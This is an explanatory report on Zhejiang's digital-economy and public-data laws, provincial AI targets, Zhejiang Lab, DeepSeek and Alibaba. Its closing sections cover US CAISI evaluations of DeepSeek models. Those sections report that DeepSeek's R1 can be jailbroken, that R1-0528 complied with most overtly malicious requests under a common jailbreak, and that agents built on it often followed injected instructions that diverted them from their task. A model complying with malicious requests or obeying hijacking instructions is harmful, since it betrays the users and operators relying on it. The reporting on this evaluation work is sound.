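# Zhejiang's digital-economy law, Zhejiang Lab and the Hangzhou AI cluster

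## What Zhejiang's data laws and AI plans say

Zhejiang is a province on China's east coast, just south of Shanghai. Its capital, Hangzhou, is home to the e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba and to younger firms such as the AI developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. Foreign users know Alibaba and DeepSeek mainly for their open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The province has backed a research institute, Zhejiang Lab, since 2017, and its officials have written many data laws and AI plans over the same period.

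Zhejiang's data laws are local regulations, passed by a provincial or city people's congress or its standing committee. They apply only in that province or city and rank below national law. A province can use them to give its agencies duties and powers, commit its own money and impose some fines, but it cannot create crimes, authorise detention or override a national statute such as the Personal Information Protection Law. Cities have less freedom because the province must approve their regulations before they take effect. Most rules for AI models themselves come from the national government. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, writes the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI.

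### The Digital Economy Promotion Regulation

The standing committee of Zhejiang's congress passed the province's main digital law, the *Digital Economy Promotion Regulation* (2020), on 24 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021. The law has 62 articles in nine chapters. Coco Feng of the *South China Morning Post* described it as the first regional law of its kind in China.

Article 2 defines the digital economy as a new economic form with data as its key factor of production, modern information networks as its main carrier, and the spread of digital technology through the rest of the economy as its driving force. Article 23 covers the digital industries proper (electronics, software, telecoms and internet services). Article 28 covers the use of digital tools to remake farming, manufacturing and services, so the Regulation also covers a textile mill that networks its looms. *Zhejiang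 Sets Goals for New Industrialisation and a High-Quality Digital Economy* (Huang, 2026) reports from an official briefing that the province aims to raise the digital economy to 60% of GDP by 2030. That goal is less startling than it sounds because the definition is so wide.

Most of the articles use the Chinese word for "shall", so on paper nearly everything in them is a duty, but many of these duties are vague. Governments from county level up shall "promote" data centres, "support" laboratories and "strengthen" cooperation between regions, and it is hard to see what evidence would prove a county in breach. The specific duties are fewer and cover assorted subjects. Where the detailed land plan requires it, for example, anyone who puts up a new building must reserve sites for mobile base stations and install ducts, power lines and equipment rooms (Article 16). A builder who ignores an order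 to correct a violation of this rule faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (Article 60), the only fine the Regulation creates. For other violations, Article 59 applies the penalties already set by national law.

The Regulation's data rules bind agencies much more than firms. An agency may use data from another agency only to carry out its own legal duties. It is responsible for the accuracy of the data it collects, and must check and correct errors by a deadline when the data authority asks (Article 20). Officials who fail to share or open data as required, leave errors uncorrected, or falsify the main digital-economy statistics face correction orders and, in serious cases, disciplinary action (Article 61). Officials have a reason to inflate these statistics because Article 4 includes digital-economy indicators in governments' performance reviews.

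The law relies mostly on encouragement for companies. Governments are to guide them towards opening their own data (Article 21) and encourage them to move their systems to the cloud (Article 29). Article 44 lists obligations for internet platforms, including on consumer protection, personal information and workers' rights, but it refers platforms back to existing laws and contracts.

The chapter on digital government (Articles 36 to 46) directs agencies to put services and paperwork online, build shared data platforms, and extend the "City Brain" systems that Hangzhou pioneered for traffic and city management. Electronic monitoring records can serve as evidence in administrative enforcement once an agency has reviewed them (Article 38). Governments must keep services usable for older people and others who struggle with smart devices (Article 46).

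The law also provides for funding but doesn't specify amounts. The province is to set up an investment fund (Article 47) and pay for research (Article 48). Science departments may hand out innovation vouchers for testing, design and similar technical services (Article 49), and digital projects get priority for land, electricity connections and energy quotas (Article 53). Under Article 58, the people behind an initiative that goes wrong escape a negative evaluation if they followed the official direction of reform, broke no legal prohibition or duty, kept to procedure, worked diligently without private gain and acted to limit the damage.

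The Regulation mentions artificial intelligence three times: in a list of new infrastructure (Article 11), in a list of technologies to combine with industry (Article 25) and in a list of products that the province may add to its central procurement catalogue (Article 50). The word "algorithm" does not appear, and no article governs how a company trains or tests a model or uses it to make decisions about people. Article 43 directs regulators to supervise new technologies in an "inclusive and prudent" way, which in Chinese practice means light supervision at first.

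Chinese lawyers call statutes of this type promotional legislation. Song (2025), in *Optimising China's Digital-Economy Legislation from the Perspective of Central–Local Interaction*, argues that the usual debate over centralising or devolving power overlooks the practical authority of local lawmaking. Song recommends turning policy into law and dividing powers between the centre and the provinces according to the subject. Zhejiang's Regulation fits this account fairly well. Its commands are weak, but it establishes which department leads (Article 5) and gives that department a permanent justification for requesting budget and staff.

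### The Public Data Regulation

In January 2022 the full provincial congress passed the Public Data Regulation, which gave agencies the detail they needed beyond Article 20. It has been in force since 1 March of that year. Public data means the data that government bodies and public-service organisations collect or produce in their work. The 2020 definition covered state organs and bodies with legal authority to run public affairs, and the 2022 law widened that scope. The Hangzhou Data Resources Administration's *Implementing Rules for Opening Public Data* (2024), which are partly based on the 2022 law, also cover suppliers of water, electricity, gas and public transport.

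"Sharing" in this law means passing data between agencies. Lin (2022), in *No Forced Collection of Biometrics for Repeat Verification*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the law sorts public data into three classes: data shared without conditions, data shared with restrictions, and data not shared. Sharing is the default. By the end of June 2021, agencies had already drawn up 1.788 million catalogue entries and gathered 62.44 billion records on the provincial platform.

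"Opening" data means releasing it to the public, and it has a parallel scale. The Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang unveils guideline to regulate public data accessibility* (2020) describes three grades based on risk: unconditional access, limited access and prohibited access. Under Hangzhou's 2024 rules, the body that holds limited-access data reviews each application for it and monitors how the applicant uses it. Shao and Xu (2026) report in *Zhejiang Half-Year Economic Report* that the province had opened more than 77 billion records by July 2026. The number of records is a poor guide to usefulness, though, because one network of weather sensors can produce millions of rows that nobody downloads.

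The 2022 law also limits biometric checks, the subject of the headline on Lin's report. Public bodies may not force people to verify their identity repeatedly by several methods or by one particular method. Once someone has proved who they are with a valid identity document, an agency may not insist on a fingerprint, iris or face scan as well. The rule applies only to bodies that manage public affairs or provide public services, so it would not have covered the private wildlife park in Hangzhou's best-known lawsuit over face recognition. Agencies may still offer face scans to people who choose them.

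### How a dataset reaches an AI developer

Zhejiang uses "authorised operation" for useful data that is too sensitive to publish. Under this arrangement, a government lets a chosen company turn public data into products without handing over the raw data. The Zhejiang government office's *Trial Measures for the Authorised Operation of Public Data* (2023), in force since 1 September 2023, set out the procedure. For example, a Hangzhou start-up might want to train a model that predicts crowding on buses, while the city's bus operator holds the journey records, including taps from passengers' travel cards.

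1. The city's data authority announces that it will accept applications in transport. The start-up applies with a third-party audit and financial report for the past year, a security pledge and its own risk assessment. It needs a record of three years without a security incident.
2. Government departments check the application, calling in outside experts if they wish. The city government decides and publishes the result. The two sides then sign an agreement, normally for three years at most, that fixes the scope, the way to calculate a reasonable return and the terms of exit.
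3. The start-up lists the data that it needs, keeping to the minimum, and the bus operator reviews the list. Personal information has to go through de-identification first, or else the passengers concerned must consent. Blanket consent does not count.
4. The start-up's engineers work inside a secure domain, a walled-off computing environment on the government's data platform. They register under their real names and sign confidentiality agreements, and the platform logs what they do. They never see the raw records. They train and validate the model on sampled, de-identified data, and with permission they can bring in data of their own.
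5. The data authority examines the finished model before it leaves the domain. Raw data must stay inside, and so must any product from which someone could restore the raw data through a "reversible" model or algorithm.
6. The start-up can sell its forecasts, but only for the application that the authority approved. It reports every year. When the agreement ends, the authority closes its access, deletes the data left in the domain and keeps the network logs for at least six months.

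The ban on reversible products is easy to apply to a spreadsheet but much harder to apply to a neural network, because large models can memorise pieces of their training data, and a determined user can sometimes extract them. The 2023 measures do not specify how much recoverable data makes a model reversible, so the reviewing official has to judge. The measures also restrict products to approved applications. This works for a crowding forecast, which has one use, but a developer that trained an open-weight language model in the secure domain could not promise to keep it to an approved purpose, because people who download it can put it to other uses. Read literally, the measures suit narrow commercial products and more or less shut out the open-weight models that made Hangzhou famous.

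Hangzhou's own programme followed within weeks. The Hangzhou government office's *Implementation Plan for the Authorised Operation of Public Data* (2023) set two deadlines: the end of 2023 for building the platform, and the end of 2025 for "valuable" products that other places could copy.

The city then passed a law on trading such products. The Hangzhou People's Congress Standing Committee's *Regulation on Promoting Data Circulation and Trading* (2024), in force since 1 March 2025, gives a company the right to hold, use and sell data products if its lawful processing substantially changed the data's content or value. This right applies unless a law or contract provides otherwise. The regulation has no chapter on penalties, and it allows regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try forms of data trading under supervision.

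### AI plans and their targets

Plans carry less legal weight than regulations but contain far more numbers. Zhejiang issued its first AI plan in December 2017, five months after the national government published its own. In the autumn of 2019, the science ministry approved two pilot zones in the province with permission to try out AI policies and applications. The Hangzhou zone emphasized running a large city. The zone in Deqing, a county to the north of Hangzhou, took on county-scale tasks, including self-driving vehicles and farming. Pilot status brings attention and some latitude, but the zones must still follow national law.

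In February 2021, the province launched a digital reform to reorganise the government's own work around shared data and common software platforms. Such platforms are of little use if departments keep their records to themselves, which explains much of the urgency behind the Public Data Regulation. The Zhejiang government's *Opinions on Deepening the Construction of Digital Government* (2022) set the goal of digitising all core government business by 2025, from market supervision to environmental protection.

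Support for AI firms became more concrete with compute vouchers, subsidies that a company can spend only on renting computing power. They grew out of the innovation vouchers in Article 49 of the 2020 law, which did not list computing among the eligible services. Hangzhou's 2024 AI measures provided for 250 million yuan in compute vouchers a year, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. The vouchers help start-ups more directly than most measures in the plans, because renting computing power is often a start-up's largest cost.

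In May 2025 the province issued 27 measures to support AI. According to GMT8 Press (2025), a news aggregator, they run from 31 May 2025 to the end of 2027. China Daily's *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry* (2025) describes a subsidy to raise demand, which covers up to 15% of the price of smart glasses, home robots and similar devices, with a cap of 2,000 yuan per item. The measures also set revenue targets for the core AI industry, the firms that the province classes as AI businesses. The target for 2027 was more than 1 trillion yuan, and GMT8 Press's *Anchoring Trillion-Dollar Industry Zhejiang Builds Artificial Intelligence Development Hub* (2025) gives the 2030 target as more than 1.2 trillion. Also in May 2025, a Hangzhou regulation came into force to promote the industry for embodied-intelligence robots, machines in which AI controls a physical body.

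The province released its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 10 February 2026. GMT8 Press's *Zhejiang* (2026) reports its AI target as 1.2 trillion yuan in core industry revenue by 2030, a figure officials had chosen nine months earlier. The Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026) gives revenue of 713.1 billion yuan for 2025, up 20% on the year. The 2030 target is not especially ambitious, since it requires growth of about 11% a year from that base and would be met in 2028 if growth continued at the 2025 rate. The trillion-yuan target for 2027 is more demanding and requires growth of a little over 18% a year.

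It is less clear what the yuan figures measure. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) cites an estimate, from a research institute under the industry ministry, of just over 1.2 trillion yuan for the whole country in 2025. In December 2026 a ministry official also put the national core industry above 1.2 trillion yuan and counted more than 6,600 AI firms, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Taken at face value, these numbers would give Zhejiang, with 2,065 core AI companies, about three-fifths of the national industry. Beijing alone was aiming for more than 550 billion yuan in 2026, according to a headline carried in Yicai's *Zhejiang: Focus on Integrated Circuits, Smart Internet of Things and High-End Software* (2026). Together, Zhejiang and Beijing would leave nothing for Shanghai or Shenzhen. The province almost certainly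 defines "core AI" more broadly than the ministry does, so its target can be meaningfully compared only with its own earlier figures.

According to Yicai's summary, a July 2026 programme for AI in manufacturing highlights chip-design software, computational lithography and defect detection. Huang reports provincial trials in 17 industrial niches, including chemical fibres in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district and biomedicine in Qiantang district. Cities have also set their own targets. Shaoxing, which borders Hangzhou, aims for more than 70 billion yuan in core AI revenue by 2030, according to China Daily's *Shaoxing unveils AI development plan for 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026). That would be about 6% of the provincial goal.

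The closing chapters of the five-year plan, printed in *Zhejiang Daily* (2026), distinguish binding targets from expected ones. The government assigns and enforces responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in public services, the environment and safety. For expected targets and all industrial development, it undertakes only to create good conditions. AI revenue falls under industrial development, so officials would break no rule if the province missed its target of 1.2 trillion. Provincial money still goes first to the plan's major tasks, and officials must monitor progress every year and carry out mid-term and final evaluations, supervised by the provincial congress.

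The plan is much more tentative about law than about industry. It says the province will deepen "forward-looking" legislative research on AI and other emerging fields, including driverless vehicles and low-altitude aviation, but it does not commit to an AI statute. It also calls for a large AI model for the police, prosecution and court system, so the province has decided to build that tool while still studying what law, if any, should govern such tools.

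Laws and plans like these are good evidence of what Zhejiang's leaders wanted, which powers they gave their agencies and, less often, how much money they promised. They cannot establish whether a bus operator ever gave a start-up access to its records, or whether a firm ever spent a voucher on computing.

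## What the laboratories and companies have produced

Hangzhou's best-known AI models come from private companies, but the province has also paid for research directly, above all at Zhejiang Lab.

### Zhejiang Lab

The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba opened Zhejiang Lab on 6 September 2017 in Hangzhou's Artificial Intelligence Town, a business park. According to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017), the province promised 5 billion yuan for buildings, recruitment and running costs. The lab was to study networks, AI, information security, sensing, and smart manufacturing and robotics. Lu Yongxiang, who led its advisory committee, expected Beijing to make it a national laboratory one day.

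In July 2023 the province appointed Wang Jian, who had founded Alibaba Cloud in 2009, as director of Zhejiang Lab. Yicai Global reported that the lab had 2,200 staff and that more than 90% of its researchers had doctorates. Wang's main project since his appointment has been the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a network of satellites that run AI models in orbit.

The project addresses a bottleneck in sending satellite data to the ground. *Sending AI into Low Earth Orbit* (Dai, 2026) reports that less than a tenth of the useful data satellites collect reaches the ground, because ground stations and radio bandwidth are scarce. A satellite with its own computer can detect that clouds have spoiled a picture and reschedule the shot, or send down a finding instead of the raw data. Two of the project's satellites carry X-ray detectors and identify gamma-ray bursts on board, which cuts their daily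 transmissions from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

The first 12 satellites went up on 14 May 2025, and two more followed in July 2026. The plan is for 1,000 by about 2032. In a Phoenix TV interview (2026), Wang admitted that he had meant to launch 50 in 2025 and blamed the shortfall partly on a failed rocket. His next target is 100 satellites in 2027. Guangming Daily (2026), in *How Far Away Is the Space Internet?*, reported in September that only six had established links and only three could share a computing task. It put the total computing power in orbit at 5 POPS, or 5 quadrillion operations a second. If these are 8-bit operations, as is usual for such figures, that equals about two or three of Nvidia's H100 chips, and even the planned 1,000 POPS would match only about 500 of them. The constellation's value therefore has to come from processing data where satellites collect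 it, since computing on the ground is far cheaper.

The lab does not build or own the satellites. Companies and universities made the two that flew in July, and the lab supplied the AI model that controls one of them, according to Zhejiang Online's *Twin Satellites Launched* (2026).

Its other large project, the science foundation model, is harder to assess. Researchers would train it on observations, experiments and simulations as well as text and code, so that it learns from both a star's spectrum and papers about stars. In a July 2026 interview for *The "Star-Picking Era" of Scientific Discovery Is Arriving* (China Youth Daily, 2026), the lab's Shi Junhui mostly explained why such a model was needed. The lab has also built a more modest product, GeoGPT, a language model for earth scientists adapted from open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

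### Zhejiang University

Zhejiang University has influenced AI policy largely through Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist who was its president from 1995 to 2006 and later a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan led the academy's study of what he called AI 2.0. In a 2016 article, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, he argued that the internet, cheap sensors and huge datasets had changed what AI should try to do. The national plan of July 2017 adopted the study's main research directions, including learning from big data, combining human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. Pan, who had helped to write the plan, then chaired its strategic advisory committee. Zhejiang's own plan of December 2017 followed the national strategy.

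The university's ethics research includes technical work such as *The Jiminy Advisor* (2023), by Beishui Liao, a logician there, and three co-authors. The paper describes a component that helps an autonomous system to act when the norms of its manufacturer, its user and the law conflict. The component represents each party's norms as formal arguments and checks whether some defeat others. If the conflict remains, it pools the parties' norms and tries again. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in the situation. Somebody still has to write those priority rules, and most of the ethical difficulty lies in writing them.

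### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, a Zhejiang University graduate, co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in the mid-2010s. The fund used machine learning to trade shares and bought large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), which are also used to train AI models. By 2021 it had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which the United States barred from sale to China in October 2022. In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek with the fund's money.

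DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the best eight, and the layer combines their outputs with that of one shared expert that always runs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so it needs far less computation than an ordinary model of the same size. It doesn't need less memory, because the chips must still hold all the experts. Routers also tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the rest poorly trained. DeepSeek's engineers addressed this by raising an expert's score when it received too few tokens and lowering it when it received too many.

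V3 became famous for its price. DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.664 million GPU hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final tuning. The company assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million GPU hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers one successful training run. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at roughly $30,000 each. The $5.6 million can be compared with another laboratory's computing bill for a final training run, but many newspapers in January 2025 compared it with American companies' whole budgets.

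R1, released that month, added reasoning to V3 through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening behaviour that earns a reward. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write a group of answers to each question, and a program checked the final result of a maths problem or ran the code. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Right answers then score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. R1-Zero's accuracy on a US maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71% without the model being shown worked examples of reasoning. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the engineers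 first trained the model on several thousand readable solutions. The method works best where a program can check the answer, and is much less useful for essays or legal opinions.

DeepSeek's more recent work has focused on cost. V4, which appeared as a preview in April 2026, could take in about a million tokens at once. V4.1 Flash, which followed on 10 September, has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion to read each token and 16 billion to write one (DeepSeek 2026). Its cache, which stores the results of text the model has already read, takes up a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation's. This matters for AI agents, which repeatedly reread the same files and instructions. At the off-peak prices in Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026), rereading 10 million tokens costs 3 cents with the cache and $1.50 without it.

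In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash scored highest on several software, cybersecurity and automation benchmarks. It trailed the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Goes Official as the Model Price War Continues*). V4.1 Flash is open-weight and free for commercial use, but few people can run it at home because its weights take up roughly 550 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter.

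This work now costs far more than a hedge fund can comfortably pay. DeepSeek raised its first outside money in June 2026, in a round that Liang led himself and that left him in control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). In October, the news site The Information reported a second round of 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. *Details of Liang Wenfeng's 100-Billion-Yuan Fundraising* (Bi, 2026) summarises the report, which puts state investors' share of the new money at 27%, up from 2% in June.

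DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount, but company registration records broadly support the reports of the fundraising. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom among the new shareholders, along with the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The new investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which the round valued at about 615.5 billion yuan. Much of the money will probably go on computing, including a large data centre that DeepSeek is reportedly building in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

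### Alibaba

Alibaba has released open-weight Qwen models since August 2023. The smallest can run on a phone, and the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters. By January 2026 they had been downloaded more than 700 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and other developers had published more than 180,000 models derived from them. The download count overstates the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. The number of derived models is somewhat better evidence of use, though many are just compressed copies.

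In 2025 Alibaba gave away its smaller Qwen models but kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its largest models at the time, behind a paid interface. When Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and its public face among outside developers, resigned in March 2026, many of those developers feared that Alibaba would close more of its models. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told staff that the open-source strategy would continue. Free models attract customers to a cloud company's servers, but they also let rival clouds offer the same product.

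Alibaba also designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. On 22 September 2026 it unveiled the Zhenwu V900, which can both train and run models, and called it China's most powerful AI chip, according to AP's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026). Wu (2026), in *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*, reports that the chip has 216 gigabytes of memory and, by T-Head's own measure, three times the performance of the previous chip, the M890. T-Head says the design allows clusters of up to 500,000 chips, but no cluster of that size exists yet. Servers built on the M890 are already in large-scale commercial use and can run models of more than 2 trillion parameters. The Zhenwu series as a whole has served more than 650 business customers.

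US export controls explain much of this effort. The rules of October 2022 cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's best chips, and a year later the United States also banned the weaker versions Nvidia had made for China, including the H800. Alibaba cancelled a planned spin-off of its cloud business in November 2023, citing the chip restrictions. Designing chips at home solves only part of the problem, because in late 2024 the United States told TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer, to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. T-Head therefore depends largely on Chinese factories, which lag behind TSMC.

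Restricted Nvidia hardware still reaches China, but at high prices. According to the report that Bi summarises, the price of a server with eight B300 chips rose during the four months of DeepSeek's second round from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek has started to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. *Polishing Hangzhou's AI Identity* (Tide News, 2026) reports that on 1 December the company released code for running its models at production scale on Huawei's Ascend chips.

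### The size of the cluster

Hangzhou's strongest showing is in a count of 169 landmark AI models released from January 2025 to September 2026. The San Francisco Bay Area produced 74 of them, Hangzhou 27 and Beijing 24, according to *Which Cities Produce the World's Large Models?* (Yicai, 2026). The research group Epoch AI compiled the data, and the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design, a state institute, sorted the models by city. A count like this gives more weight to companies that release many models, such as Alibaba. It also appears to assign each model to where the parent company is registered, although Alibaba and DeepSeek both employ researchers in Beijing.

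In September, Hangzhou's mayor, Du Xuliang, said the city had 938 core AI firms, with revenue of 270.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier (People's Daily Online, 2026, *Hangzhou's Core AI Revenue Reaches 270.5 Billion Yuan*). Only 69 of the firms had revenue above 1 billion yuan, and six were above 10 billion. These figures use the same loose definition as the provincial totals, which also vary. Early in 2026, *Racing for New Tracks* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reported provincial revenue of about 680 billion yuan for 2025, and the Hangzhou government later gave 713.1 billion.

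In early 2025 the Chinese press began to call six Hangzhou start-ups the "six little dragons". They are DeepSeek, the walking-robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, BrainCo, Manycore and Game Science. BrainCo makes devices that read brain signals, Manycore sells 3D design software, and Game Science made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The group reflects the city's success with technical start-ups in general more than with AI in particular.

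### State support or private initiative?

Chinese official media usually credit policy for Hangzhou's rise. Tide News links it to a campaign to make Hangzhou the country's leading city for AI, although DeepSeek had released R1 eleven months before the campaign was announced in December 2025. Much earlier state actions make a better case for the state's role. The public Zhejiang University educated Liang and the founders of Deep Robotics and Manycore, and national internet controls shielded Chinese platforms from Google and other foreign rivals while Alibaba grew. Compute vouchers lower costs for small firms, and public money now helps pay for the largest investments. If the reported 27% is right, state investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round, more than five times what the province promised Zhejiang Lab in 2017.

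The case for private initiative rests on who paid and when. Alibaba built its cloud business years before Zhejiang had an AI plan. High-Flyer bought its chips to trade shares, and its profits paid for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June 2026, and state investors supplied only 2% of that first round. Officials could hardly have picked DeepSeek as a winner, since it began as a hedge fund's side project. This account is weaker at explaining why the other 900 or so firms gathered in the same city. One founder's good judgement does not explain that, although Alibaba's former employees and its demand for suppliers probably explain part of it.

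Legal scholars who have studied the relationship doubt that the two explanations are rivals. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents for firms including Alibaba Cloud. They found that the state usually holds minority stakes and leaves daily management to the founders, while local governments steer firms more with money than with orders. Contracts and regulations tightly limit what firms may do with government data, and firms often prefer other sources. This weakens the popular theory that Chinese AI companies owe their success to unlimited state data. Cheng and Lim did not try to measure how much any of this added to the firms' output.

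Counts of models, firms and revenue cannot show which explanation is right either, because they would look the same under each. Most of them also come from governments and state institutes that have an interest in the answer. Comparing cities helps a little. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen also adopted generous AI policies, so subsidies alone cannot explain why Hangzhou leads China in landmark models. A proper test would need records of which firms received vouchers, contracts or investment, and when, so that they could be compared with similar firms that received nothing.

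For now, private initiative explains the models that made Hangzhou famous better than state support does, while state support accounts for nearly all of Zhejiang Lab. The two will be harder to separate for DeepSeek's next models, which state shareholders are helping to fund.

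## Tests of the Hangzhou models and governments' responses

Alibaba and DeepSeek publish much less about the safety of their models than about their performance. Alibaba, which has the longer record, set up a technology ethics committee with outside advisers in September 2022. A year later it issued a white paper with a state standards institute on managing the risks of generative AI. Its most practical contribution is Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models released in September 2025 that label prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. The middle label lets each developer choose how strict to be, and the categories include politically sensitive topics as well as violence and self-harm. Developers who download Qwen don't have to install Qwen3Guard, and it protects only the products that use it.

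DeepSeek published little on safety until September 2025, when *Nature* printed its R1 paper with a safety assessment. DeepSeek's researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. They gave a higher rating to R1 combined with the risk-control system that screens traffic on DeepSeek's own service, but people who run the downloaded weights do not get that system. They also admitted that users could jailbreak R1 (get around its refusals) and that further training could strip the safeguards from a public model.

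Alibaba and DeepSeek both signed the safety commitments organised in December 2024 by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. The 17 signatories also included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up risk-management teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of frontier systems. The commitments carry no penalties. They also omit a promise to define levels of risk at which a company would stop developing or releasing a model, the main feature of the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

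### CAISI's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published its first study of DeepSeek in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the study compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

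The best US model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark, but the gap varied widely. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later study of a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reprints many of the scores. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 40%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the best US score was 66.7%, compared with 54.8% for V3.1. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best US model scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%.

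DeepSeek also did worse on cost, which surprised people who knew it for low prices. One US model matched V3.1's performance for 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use if it needs more tokens to finish the same job.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on frontier US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

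The study came from the US government, a rival of China's, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His claim fits the cybersecurity scores much better than the general-knowledge scores.

CAISI's second study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, appeared in May 2026. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. To get that number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

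1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

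DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of only about two months. The difference comes mostly from three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |

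V4 Pro scored within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the other six benchmarks in the comparison. Several of these are mathematics tests on which every leading model now scores above 90%, so they barely distinguish between the models.

Outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built itself and has not released, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only a sample of the tasks. CAISI replies that it fixed its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results, which answers the charge of cherry-picking but doesn't let anyone else rerun the test. Keeping the benchmark private does mean that models cannot have seen the questions in training. I think it would be a bigger mistake to apply the "eight months" figure to every skill, because the lag is much shorter in mathematics than in cybersecurity. The figure also describes April 2026, before DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

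The cost result reversed the 2025 finding. V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI can fairly be criticized for using a single comparator, the only US model left after it excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. But this filter made the test harder for DeepSeek by selecting its cheapest serious rival. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failures. DeepSeek's cost position improved between the two studies, but they used different comparators and benchmarks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

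### Censorship in the answers and in the weights

Chinese rules give developers a strong reason to train models to avoid political subjects. A national technical standard of February 2024 directs providers of public chatbots to test them on a bank of forbidden questions and ensure that they refuse at least 95%. It also limits refusals of acceptable questions to 5%.

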